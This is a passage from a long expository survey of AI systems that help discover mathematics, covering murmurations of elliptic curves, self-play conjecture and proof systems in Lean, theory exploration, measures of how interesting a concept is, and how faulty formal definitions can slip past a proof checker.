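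Pozdnyakov took curves whose *conductors* lay between 7,500 and 10,000. The conductor is a whole number that records the primes at which a curve degenerates. He, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, count 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1 in this range, treating curves with identical a_p as one. For each prime, Pozdnyakov averaged a_p over all the curves of one rank:

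f_r(p) = (sum of a_p(E) over the curves E of rank r) / (number of such curves)

The averages for the two ranks formed waves that roughly mirrored each other, and both grew taller and longer as p increased. Even a small sample shows the effect. These averages, from He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, cover 256 curves of even rank and 190 of odd rank, with conductors from 200 to 400:

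| Prime | 2 | 13 | 31 | 53 | 71 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rank | 0.14 | 0.77 | −0.27 | −1.48 | −0.52 | 0.70 |
| Odd rank | −0.24 | −2.26 | −1.05 | 1.51 | 0.46 | −1.79 |

At 13 the curves of odd rank have more solutions, as number theorists would expect, but at 53 they have fewer. Pozdnyakov was pleased to have finished the assignment, and Lee recognised that the pattern was surprising. Oliver thought the plot looked like a flock of birds, and Lee looked up the word for it.

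The discovery needed some luck. The database listed curves by conductor, and under other orderings the waves would have disappeared. Experts also usually rescale a_p to a fixed range, which makes the waves much less visible, but Pozdnyakov hadn't learned to do this. The discovery didn't require advanced AI, and number theorists have remarked that someone could have spotted the pattern in data from the 1950s.

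Machine learning contributed more than the initial puzzle. The team also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of inputs that varies most across a dataset, and the weights formed the same wave. By Oliver's account, though, the team only later understood these oscillations to be the murmurations. He and colleagues report that more advanced tools, such as saliency scores, also detect murmurations, but that the results are dominated by Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists had used for decades to estimate rank. A researcher who followed the strongest signal, as the knot team had done, could therefore have rediscovered these sums instead of finding murmurations.

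### From a picture to a theorem

In the original paper, the team fitted the waves with functions of the form A·p^α·sin(B·p^β), with β always close to 0.5, but could not explain the oscillation and called it "completely mysterious". Andrew Sutherland, who helps run the database, computed more than a billion further curves and found that the waves keep their shape at every scale. If we double the conductors, the peaks occur at primes about twice as large. Similar waves appeared for other objects in number theory. Sutherland wrote to two leading experts, Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, who had no explanation either.

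*Murmurations* (2023), by Sarnak's student Nina Zubrilina, deals with *modular forms*, functions with coefficients that play the role of a_p. Zubrilina proved that the averages approach a definite curve as the conductors grow, and gave an exact formula for it. This is close to an explication in Carnap's sense, because "murmuration" had been a name for something people saw in a plot, and after her theorem mathematicians could treat it as a limit and calculate it.

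The theorem doesn't settle the original case of elliptic curves. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) quotes Will Sawin and Sutherland's remark that elliptic curves form only "a thin subset" of the forms the theorem covers. An average over a large set need not hold for a small part of it. Sawin and Sutherland offered a conjecture for elliptic curves in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025). Height measures the size of the numbers in a curve's equation. Others have proved that murmurations occur in further families, including Dirichlet characters, which are periodic functions on the whole numbers. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) accordingly defines murmurations more generally, as a subtle correlation between the rank (or a related sign) and the coefficients in a large family of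 objects.

This is strong evidence that mathematicians have taken up the discovery, because much of the work comes from people who had no part in making it. That work was still going on in November 2026, when *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) appeared. Yang-Hui He concedes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the discovery fails one part of the Birch test, a proposed standard for AI discoveries, because people were involved throughout.

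### Whether newer systems can do the people's part

In June 2026, Burtsev, He and colleagues wrote in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that human experts still decided which machine-made conjectures to pursue. By November, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues had given most such decisions to a language model agent in *PatternMiner*. The agent chooses something to predict, generates examples, trains and examines a small model, states a conjecture, checks the literature, searches for counterexamples and attempts a proof.

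| Step | Knots, 2021 | Elliptic curves, 2022 | PatternMiner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the subject | People | People | People |
| Choose the data | People | People | Agent |
| Show that prediction is possible | Neural network | Logistic regression | Small models |
| Find the source of the signal | Saliency scores | A student, by averaging | Agent |
| State the pattern | People | People | Agent |
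| Test it on new cases | People | People | Agent |
| Prove it | People | People, for related objects | Agent |

Zeng and colleagues gave the agent five problems from a well-known list in algebraic combinatorics, and it proved new theorems on four of them. For one of these, the combinatorial invariance conjecture, it showed that any counterexample in the next unsettled case would have to meet certain restrictions. OpenAI resolved the whole conjecture soon afterwards.

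People still made one decisive choice, on one of the problems, which concerns whole numbers that count the solutions to certain geometric questions. The agent was studying when these numbers are zero. A standard kind of test uses only some of the dimensions involved. The agent found a zero that the test could detect only by using five dimensions, then looked for one that needed six, and then seven. The researchers told it to look for a general construction. It found one and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough. Lee had similarly recognised that Pozdnyakov's plot was more than the answer to an assignment.

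It is also unclear how much the small models helped. In a controlled comparison, evidence from intervening on a model's internal workings led to rules that generalised better. But in another test, features extracted with a popular interpretability method predicted no better than random combinations of the same network's activity (0.9854 against 0.9855, where 1 is perfect).

PatternMiner's summary lists new theorems, formulas and an algorithm for quantities that mathematicians already used, but none seems to introduce a quantity comparable to the natural slope. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes a system that automates part of what the knot team did with braids. One agent fits conjectures to data while a second, "skeptical" agent changes which data the first receives. But the first agent can build its statements only from the variables and logical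 symbols people give it, so it too works in a fixed vocabulary.

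## Language models that pose conjectures and write definitions

Unlike HR, language models don't have a fixed vocabulary. Their training text contains definitions from every branch of mathematics, along with the statements that mathematicians thought worth making, so a model can write a new definition on request and imitate human choices about what to state. But the same training makes it hard to tell whether a good lemma from a model is new or repeats something in the training data, whereas anyone can trace how HR's rules led to the refactorable numbers.

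### Learning by posing problems

One way to rule out copying is to train a model without human mathematics. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) starts with an untrained language model and the axioms of a subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). The system, Minimo, generates statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. An untrained model produces gibberish, so Minimo restricts it at every step to symbols that could continue a well-formed statement. For example, only an expression for a number can follow "2 +".

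Minimo is designed to generate statements that are hard but provable. When it finds a proof, it calculates how probable that proof was under the current model. It labels a statement hard if its proof is among the least probable 10%, and trivial if its proof is in the most probable half. The model learns to generate statements with a given label, and Minimo then uses it to generate hard ones. As the model gets better at proving, statements that used to be hard become trivial.

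At first Minimo could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, which left it little to learn from, so Poesia and colleagues had it learn from failed proof searches too. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the system then records 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal. Without this step, Minimo settled into posing easy conjectures in all three subjects.

With it, the average proof of a generated conjecture in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also got better at proving a set of 45 theorems from a logic textbook and a game that teaches Lean, although it never trained on them.

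The conjectures were less impressive. In group theory, the one that needed the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity, so multiplying by it changes nothing, and the conclusion reduces to the hypothesis, e = (g⁻¹)². Minimo mostly made statements harder by making them longer, because its library never grew beyond the axioms and definitions it started with. It couldn't reuse its own theorems as lemmas, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. AM had stalled for a similar reason, when its definitions grew to half a page of code.

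Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, started instead from a model that could already write proofs in Lean, and trained it in two roles. Each round works as follows:

1. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts to prove the new statement, and Lean checks them.
3. The prover trains on its correct proofs, leaving out those of easy statements.
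4. The conjecturer trains on the statements that the prover could only just prove.

"Only just" has an exact meaning here. If P(c) is the share of attempts at conjecture c that succeeded, the conjecturer trains on c only if

0 < P(c) ≤ 1/4

which means between one and eight successes in 32 attempts. The proof must also use the lemma from step 1, which keeps the conjecture relevant. A rough test of elegance then divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and removes the lowest fifth, which should discourage padding like Minimo's. Finally, Dong and Ma weighted the remaining conjectures to match the mix of topics in a set of unproved problems, because otherwise the conjecturer might settle on a single topic.

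STP proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 problems in the LeanWorkbook dataset after generating 3.6 million conjectures and attempting 241 million proofs. The best earlier method proved about 13%. It learned only from the dataset's own problems and ran out of successful proofs to learn from. In a related experiment with another proof checker, Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved problems succeeded, while the prover proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures.

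Newer provers are far stronger, so these scores now matter less than the kind of statement the reward produced. Dong and Ma picked three examples from the last round. In the first, STP started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. In the second, it generalised an infinite sum by replacing a particular number with a variable. In the third, it started from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, and conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, which is true but pointless because the remainder is always 0.

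All three would pass as exercises. The reward measures how hard a statement is for one prover at one moment, and a statement can be hard without being worth proving. STP also never adds a definition. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses when this kind of loop can enlarge the set of theorems a system can prove, but a system can prove more theorems without introducing any new concepts.

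### Exploring a new theory

Theory exploration instead aims to find useful laws about functions that someone has just defined. *Conjectures, Tests and Proofs* (Johansson and Smallbone, 2021) describes QuickSpec, a program that does this. It builds expressions from the user's functions, smallest first, and evaluates them at random values. If two expressions always agree, it conjectures that they are equal. Once it has found that x · 0 = 0, it never again builds an expression containing x · 0, which keeps the search manageable.

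When the user supplied 0, 1, addition, multiplication and the greatest common divisor (gcd), QuickSpec found 23 laws in about five seconds. Many are standard, such as x + y = y + x. Others are less obvious, such as gcd(x · x, 2) = gcd(x, 2), which holds because 2 is prime.

QuickSpec also found 35 laws about a software library for describing music, including all 12 axioms that the library's author had written by hand. But people first had to specify when two pieces of music are equal. By default, QuickSpec compares how the pieces are written down, so it treats a melody followed by a zero-length rest as different from the melody alone. Johansson and Smallbone switched to the library author's definition, under which two pieces are equal if they sound the same when performed. Choosing this definition was the conceptual step in the example, and QuickSpec had no way to do it.

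In *Exploring Mathematical Conjecturing with Large Language Models*, Johansson and Smallbone (2023) asked GPT-4 for lemmas about several Isabelle theories.

| Theory | What GPT-4 proposed |
|---|---|
| A sorting program | Seven lemmas, all correct and useful, on a subject it had probably seen in training |
| Functions for combining and rotating drawings | 14 lemmas, 7 of them correct |
| The same, in a better run | 8 lemmas, 6 of them correct, including that eight turns of 45 degrees change nothing |
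| The same, with meaningless names | Only generic laws, such as associativity |
| Probability logic | Many standard theorems, and generalisations of lemmas in the file |
| Forcing, a technique in set theory | Only lemmas that were already in the file |

The renaming test is the most informative. When "Drawing" was renamed "Monkey" and "beside" was renamed "hello", GPT-4 stopped producing lemmas specific to drawings, although the definitions still specified exactly what the functions did. GPT-4 had been relying on the meanings of the names. QuickSpec ignores names, so it would have produced the same laws. GPT-4 could also reproduce QuickSpec's exact output format, which suggested that its training data included the program's files. These results are from a 2023 model, and current models should do much better with unfamiliar definitions. But recall becomes harder to distinguish from discovery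 as training data grows.

The two approaches can be combined. In Alhessi, First and colleagues' *Lemmanaid* (2025), a language model proposes only the shape of a lemma, such as

H(x, H(y, z)) = H(H(x, y), z)

and a conventional program tries every suitable function in place of H. Addition gives a true law and subtraction a false one, which a counterexample checker can catch. Lemmanaid recovered 50% of the human-written lemmas in a test set from Isabelle's main library, and 28% in one from a larger archive. On a theory of octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers, it recovered 79%, compared with 62% for a language model alone and 23% for the best existing tool that used no language model. These are rediscovery tests, so a valuable lemma that no person had written down would have earned nothing.

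*Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs* (2024) takes a simpler approach that doesn't need a strong theorem prover, using computation to discard a model's false conjectures. It repeats Johansson and Smallbone's warning that the remaining conjectures may already exist in the training data.

### Conjectures written in Lean

Lean lets researchers generate and filter conjectures in bulk. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and asked for slight variations on their theorems. The system fed the novel conjectures back to the model to prompt more, for up to 15 rounds per file.

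| Filter | What it removes | Conjectures left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12,289 |
| Lean can parse the statement | Syntax errors | 10,950 |
| The command "exact?" finds no proof | Statements that follow at once from Mathlib or an earlier conjecture | 4,130 |
| The tool "aesop" finds no proof | Statements that a standard automatic method can prove | 3,776 |

"Novel" in this table means only that no single stored theorem settles the statement. An old textbook result counts as novel if nobody has added it to Mathlib, and so does an uninteresting combination of two known theorems. False statements also pass the last two filters easily, since neither tool can prove them. Onda and colleagues used a separate model to try to prove 192 topology conjectures, with 128 attempts at each. The model proved 47 of them, and 49 after training on the same set, but nobody knows how many of the rest are true.

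A better check on novelty would compare a statement with the whole mathematical literature. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a complete Lean-based system for verifying novelty automatically, but concludes that the system does not solve the problem.

In a follow-up by much the same team, *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) looked for one specific theorem. They supplied three definitions from topology. The *interior* of a set A contains the points with some room around them inside A, and the *closure* of A is A together with its boundary points.

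- A is *semi-open* if it lies inside the closure of its interior.
- A is *α-open* if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior.
- A is *pre-open* if it lies inside the interior of its closure.

They called these P1, P2 and P3 so that the model couldn't rely on the names. The target theorem was that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open. Neither semi-open nor pre-open sets have this property. For example, the closed intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are both semi-open, but their intersection is the single point 1, which isn't semi-open because its interior is empty. The theorem is the hardest part of proving that the α-open sets form a topology, which is a good reason to define them.

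The system first writes a statement and then makes up to 16 attempts to prove it, adding each success to the context for later rounds. In a simpler version, the model writes a statement and its proof together. Kasaura and colleagues explain the difference with a small model. Suppose the language model writes statement T with probability s, and an attempt to prove T succeeds with probability r. The chance of getting T as a theorem is then proportional to

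- s · r if the model writes both together
- s · (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ) if it gets up to N attempts at each statement

If two statements are equally likely, but the easy one has r = 0.9 and the hard one has r = 0.05, the simpler version produces the easy one 18 times as often as the hard one. With 16 attempts, the ratio falls to about 1.8, so hard theorems have a much better chance.

The experiment supported this. Over 20 runs, the simpler version produced an average of 328 theorems and never found the target. The full system averaged 106 but found the target in five runs. The model, again o3, could not prove the theorem without the context the system had built up, so it is unlikely to have simply recalled the proof. Kasaura and colleagues didn't use GPT-5 because it performed too well from the start.

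This is a real rediscovery, and the theorem is relevant to judging the definition's value. But people had chosen the definition already knowing it was fruitful. The system therefore helped with one step of a deconfusion project, testing a definition that someone else had proposed.

### Inventing a concept and encoding one

None of these systems introduces a concept, and some cannot. The prompt for LeanConjecturer requires every output to begin with the word "theorem", which rules out definitions, and Kasaura and colleagues' prompts have much the same effect. *Mathematical Scientific Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jansari, Toxtli Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies published up to the end of 2025, and lists conjectures, theorems, lemmas, axioms and counterexamples as the knowledge such systems generate, but not definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues had noticed the same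 gap when they built FERMAT. The absence of definitions therefore reflects what researchers asked for, and is weak evidence about what language models can do.

In two projects from 2026, AI agents had to write many formal definitions for the mathematical objects in the proofs. Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups.

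That work takes judgment. An elliptic curve, for example, can be defined as an equation whose coefficients satisfy a condition, or as a certain kind of smooth curve with a chosen point. The two definitions describe the same objects, but each makes different theorems easy to prove. Definitions in Lean must also cover cases that textbooks leave out. Division by zero has to give some value, and in Mathlib that value is 0.

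But the agents were encoding concepts that people had invented. Mathematicians had already decided that elliptic curves were worth defining, agreed on which objects counted, and proved the theorems that made the concept useful. An explication starts from a notion that people have not yet agreed on in this way. The agents probably also needed auxiliary definitions, found in no textbook, to keep long arguments manageable. Those would be composed definitions, and it would be interesting to know whether mathematicians find any of them useful elsewhere.

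Encoding can still clarify a subject. Two of the aims of Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, are to clarify exactly what each conjecture means and to reveal which definitions Mathlib lacks. Encoding partly defined concepts might also help alignment researchers, provided they can tell when the encoding is wrong.

### How a wrong definition gets past the checker

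Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of someone who wants to state that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but instead writes that every prime equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean accepts a short proof of it. A formal statement can also be weaker than its author claims, or describe a different object from the one intended.

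Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. Suppose an agent defines a perfect number as one that equals the sum of its divisors, leaving out the word "proper", which would exclude the number itself. The divisors of any number above 1 include 1 and the number itself, so they add up to more than the number, and no number above 1 is perfect under this definition. The agent can then prove in a line or two that no odd number above 1 is perfect, a statement that mathematicians have struggled with for centuries. Every step would be valid, and the theorem would look right to anyone who didn't read the definition.

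Similar mistakes are common when people or programs translate mathematics in bulk. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the LeanWorkbook problems that STP had failed to prove. Four were bad translations, and 13 could not be proved, some because the original problem had left out an assumption.

The simplest protection is to test a definition on known cases. For example, 6 is a perfect number, but the faulty definition excludes it. Soares and colleagues found the flaw in utility indifference similarly, by comparing a correct theorem with an example involving a coin. Another protection is to check laws that the defined object should obey. In the theory of drawings, GPT-4 proposed that two turns of 45 degrees equal one of 90 degrees. Johansson and Smallbone were surprised to find this false, because the code for the 45-degree turn contained a bug. QuickSpec had not suggested the law because it reports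 only what holds for the functions as written. A language model's guesses about what *should* be true are therefore useful even when they turn out false, but they depend on the concept being familiar and having a recognisable name.

How much a project needs such checks depends on its final statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anyone can read it without looking at the agents' definitions. If an agent had defined modular forms wrongly inside the proof, the error might have wasted a lot of work, but it couldn't have made the theorem false, provided nobody added an axiom.

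The classification is more exposed to faulty definitions because its statement contains them. It says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. A definition that left out a real group would make the theorem false, so no proof could pass, but a proof could still pass if a definition were too broad. In the extreme case, defining "sporadic" as "any finite simple group outside the families" would make the theorem trivial. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and confirm that they describe exactly the groups on the list, which is possible because mathematicians had already worked out that list.

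## How a system decides which concepts are worth keeping

A program with a few production rules can make more concepts than anyone could read. HR can often turn one concept into about 20 others in one step, so five steps could produce 20⁵, or 3.2 million, before counting the concepts it makes by combining two. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) compares how HR and four other programs chose among their results. Choosing is difficult because a program often has to score a concept as soon as it creates it, but mathematicians may not find out what a concept is good for until much later.

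AM relied heavily on its user to decide which concepts were worth keeping. Of its 43 heuristics for judging a concept, 33 based their judgment on the interest of something related, so one interesting concept could raise the scores of those around it. The user could start this process by naming a concept, because AM treated a name as a sign of interest. Naming division, for example, greatly increased the chance that AM would find the number of divisors and then the primes. AM could invent only about 170 concepts, so this guidance mattered a lot. The familiar names that the user gave to AM's concepts therefore influenced its search, which is another reason to give AM less credit for its rediscoveries.

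### HR's measures

HR scored each concept on several measures and added the scores, using weights the user chose. Tsoukalas and colleagues later rebuilt five of these measures for FERMAT. For example, suppose a program has found 50 concepts about the numbers from 1 to 12, including the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by their number of divisors, and has used that concept to build four of the others.

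| Measure | Formula | Score for "refactorable" |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 / (number of concepts with exactly these examples) | 1/1 = 1 |
| Parsimony | 1 / (number of entries in each example) | 1/1 = 1 |
| Productivity | (concepts built from this one) / (all concepts) | 4/50 = 0.08 |
| Applicability | examples / (examples + non-examples) | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 / (steps needed to construct it) | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

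Each example of the concept "a divides n" is a pair of numbers, so its parsimony is only 1/2. If the program found a second definition that picked out the same numbers, the novelty of both would fall to 1/2.

The novelty formula in the table follows Colton and colleagues, who say that a concept is less novel the more often its classification has already appeared. Tsoukalas and colleagues print a different formula, the share of concepts that have the same examples, which is highest for the *least* novel concepts. If their program used the formula as printed, that may help explain why novelty did no better than chance in their tests.

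These measures can conflict. HR originally measured parsimony by the size of a concept's whole table, which favours concepts with few examples, while applicability favours concepts with many. For example, a program might keep the concept of even primes because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only one, or reject it because it has only one example. Much of the judgment therefore lies in choosing the weights, and in HR a person chose them.

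Some of HR's scores changed as its theory grew. A concept's comprehensibility stayed the same unless HR found a simpler definition, but HR recalculated novelty whenever it added a counterexample to its data. It also raised the scores of concepts that appeared in surprising conjectures or in theorems with long proofs. Productivity is probably the closest measure to how mathematicians judge a concept, but every new concept starts with a productivity of zero.

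### Learning a measure from a textbook

Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a program to learn what to look for. Their system, FERMAT, stores a theory as a growing graph whose nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems. An arrow from one node to another means the system used the first to make the second. At each step, the system can apply one of nine rules for making definitions, apply one of four rules for making conjectures, or send a conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover.

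One of the nine rules repeats a function a variable number of times. It makes it possible to build much of arithmetic from zero, equality and the operation "add one":

1. Adding one to x, n times over, gives x + n.
2. Starting from 0 and adding x, n times over, gives x × n.
3. If y = x × z for some z, then x divides y.
4. Counting the numbers that divide y gives its number of divisors.
5. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes.

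With good scoring programs, FERMAT reached the fourth step. When it started with definitions of addition, multiplication and divisibility, it also found powers and primes.

The system receives a reward of 1 whenever it adds a node that is on a list of targets, and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. Since most steps earn nothing, the system also needs a measure I(m, S), which estimates how promising a concept m is within the current theory S. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked for the measure that leads to the most targets. Their method, EvoAbstract, treats each candidate measure as a short Python program and evolves these programs:

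1. A language model sees some of the best programs so far and writes new ones.
2. FERMAT runs with each new program, and the number of targets it reaches is that program's score.
3. In every eighth round, the model also picks out useful pieces of the best programs and stores them as functions that later programs can use.

Without the last step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier system for evolving programs. The table shows the average number of targets found in a one-minute run. The first two columns use the same list of 180 targets, and the last column, for a number system with only 27 elements, uses a list of 67.

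| How the system chose concepts | From zero and "add one" | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Parsimony | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Applicability | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
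| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Comprehensibility, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, did better alone than in an equal mix with the other measures. Evolved measures scored considerably higher, especially when starting from basic arithmetic. The benefit of storing functions is much less clear. EvoAbstract's small lead over FunSearch in the middle column is well within the variation between its four runs (a standard deviation of 10.5), and FunSearch did better from the other two starting points. The stored functions sped up early progress, but later the language model had difficulty writing programs different enough to improve the score.

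Even 24 targets is only 13% of the list, and few of them were conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest this is because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to define a concept. The best measures also gave equality too high a score, which led to many redundant or empty statements. By the time the system found the primes, the graph was usually so large that the system did little with them. GPT-4o-mini evolved the programs, so some of this would surely improve with newer models and longer runs.

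Like other rediscovery tests, the reward gives no credit for a good concept that is missing from its list, and a stronger model would not fix that. Training of this kind can find the features that good concepts in number theory share, and those features may be useful in other subjects. But a subject whose basic terms are still in dispute has no textbook to supply the target concepts.

### Definitions that shorten a theory

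Compression offers a way to score a definition without a list of correct answers. Suppose a condition takes 30 symbols to write and a theory uses it ten times. Writing it out each time takes 300 symbols. If we give it a one-symbol name instead, we need 30 symbols for the condition, 2 for the name and a sign meaning "is defined as", and 10 for the ten uses, or 42 in all. For a condition of L symbols that a theory uses n times, a name saves

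nL − (n + L + 2)

symbols. The 30-symbol condition is worth naming if the theory uses it even twice (34 symbols against 60). A three-symbol condition is worth naming only from the third use (8 against 9).

The savings multiply when definitions build on one another. If each definition mentions the previous one twice, each stays short, but the full expansion doubles in length at every level. After 20 levels, it is about a million times its original length.

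In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each Mathlib entry as written, and again after replacing every term with its definition until only basic symbols remained. The written length stays about the same however many layers of definitions an entry rests on, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

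To interpret this, Aksenov and colleagues compared two simple models. In the first, order doesn't matter, as when counting with ones. Writing 999 takes 999 ones, but only 27 symbols with names for ten and a hundred. A short list of names, one for each power of ten, makes every number exponentially shorter to write. In the second model, order matters, as it does in a formal proof. The number of possible strings then grows exponentially with their length, and the researchers proved that a modest supply of names can't shorten all of them by more than a constant factor. Mathlib behaves like the counting model, even though its proofs are strings in which order matters. They conclude that the mathematics people value is a tiny and unusually compressible part of all valid deductions, and that AI agents should look for new mathematics where compression is possible.

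They suggest two scores for this purpose. One is high for a short statement with a very long proof, and the other is high for an entry that definitions greatly shorten. But Mathlib contains only what people chose to write, and its contributors probably prefer short entries, so the constant written length may partly reflect their style.

Compression is also an imperfect guide to whether a definition clears up confusion. Carnap replaced the single notion of "confirms" with two, which made the vocabulary longer but let people stop deriving absurd conclusions. A count of symbols would reflect this benefit only if it included all the exceptions and repairs that the muddled notion would otherwise have needed. Like productivity, compression also depends on how often people use a definition, which nobody knows when the definition is new.

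### Concepts that make new moves possible

Asvin G. (2026) argues in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* that a concept can do more than shorten what people already know. On this account, a concept is anything that reshapes a search landscape, the tree of all sequences of moves open to someone working on a problem.

If we remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the 62 squares that are left. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. A computer could also prove this by trying every arrangement, though we would learn almost nothing from each failure about the remaining arrangements. The colour argument also proves the same result for every larger board with an even number of squares on each side.

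Asvin G. calls colouring an *explicit* concept, because it adds a move, counting colours, that isn't available to someone who can only place dominoes. An *implicit* concept leaves the moves as they are and changes which ones a solver tries first, like AlphaGo's trained sense of which moves look promising. Explicit concepts have the further advantage that people can share them and combine them with others. Asvin G. lists five things that make a concept good:

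| Quality | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information density | One step settles as much as many steps did before | Counting colours instead of trying arrangements |
| Breadth | It helps with a whole family of problems | Euler's method for the bridges of Königsberg, which works for any such puzzle |
| Decomposability | It splits a problem into parts that people can check separately | Germ theory, which let doctors ask whether a bacterium was present and whether a drug killed it |
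| Generativity | It raises questions that nobody could ask before | How many colours a graph needs if linked points must differ |
| Transfer | It reveals a structure that distant fields share | Euler's formula, which connects counting with shape |

Euler solved the Königsberg bridge problem by counting the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who enters a place must also leave it, so a route that crosses every bridge once can have an odd number of bridges only where it starts and where it ends. All four places in Königsberg had an odd number, so no such route existed. This approach led to the general concept of a graph, and then to Euler's formula. If a graph divides the surface of a sphere into faces, then V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. On a surface with g holes the result is 2 − 2g, so these counts show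 how many holes the surface has.

Asvin G. thinks compression is not enough mainly because concepts should also be generative, meaning that they let people ask new questions. When mathematicians restated questions about prime numbers in terms of the zeta function, they got a shorter description of known patterns and could also ask where the function equals zero, a natural question that is very awkward to state in the old terms. Soares wanted much the same from a theory of agents.

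These criteria describe good concepts well, but they would be hard to turn into a score. We could estimate information density by comparing how long a solver takes with and without a concept, and productivity gives a rough idea of breadth. Generativity is harder to estimate, because a program would have to judge whether the new questions were worth asking.

Asvin G. suggests that a system could start with a simpler method, turning a condition into a definition when it keeps appearing in different proofs, as group theorists probably did with normal subgroups. This would put the compression example into practice. Asvin G. also says that a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a single problem. The model's weights do stay fixed, but it can still define a term early in its reasoning and use it later, so whether it creates explicit concepts depends on what it writes.

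### Comparing scores with mathematicians' choices

All these proposals rest on someone's idea of what mathematicians value. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared such scores with choices that mathematicians had already made. The main test covers the 237,115 theorems in Mathlib that people wrote by hand, and uses three signs that someone singled a theorem out:

- The documentation of its file lists it among the main results (3,205 theorems).
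- It appears on a curated list, such as a well-known list of 100 famous theorems (414).
- Its description calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684).

Gangloff measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, a program might give two famous theorems 9 and 5 points, and three ordinary ones 7, 4 and 2. The famous theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 5 against 7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Gangloff compared theorems only with others from the same branch of mathematics.

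The features available in advance describe the statement and its proof, such as their lengths and how many layers of earlier results they build on. A simple statistical model learned how much weight to give each feature. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 language model that rated each theorem from 0 to 9 after seeing only its statement. The last column comes from a separate test on definitions.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems | Main definitions |
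|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof compared with statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | – |
| Layers of earlier results | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | – |
| Later use | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| All features known in advance | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Language-model judge | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Features and judge together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | – |

These results are encouraging for theorems. The combination of features did better than any single one, but the size of a fully expanded proof, which is close to what Aksenov and colleagues measure, reached 0.71 to 0.72 on its own, which gives the compression view some support. Judgments were also largely shared, since a single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power for each kind of choice, and separate weights for each branch of mathematics did no better. Later use added nothing once the model had the features known in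 advance.

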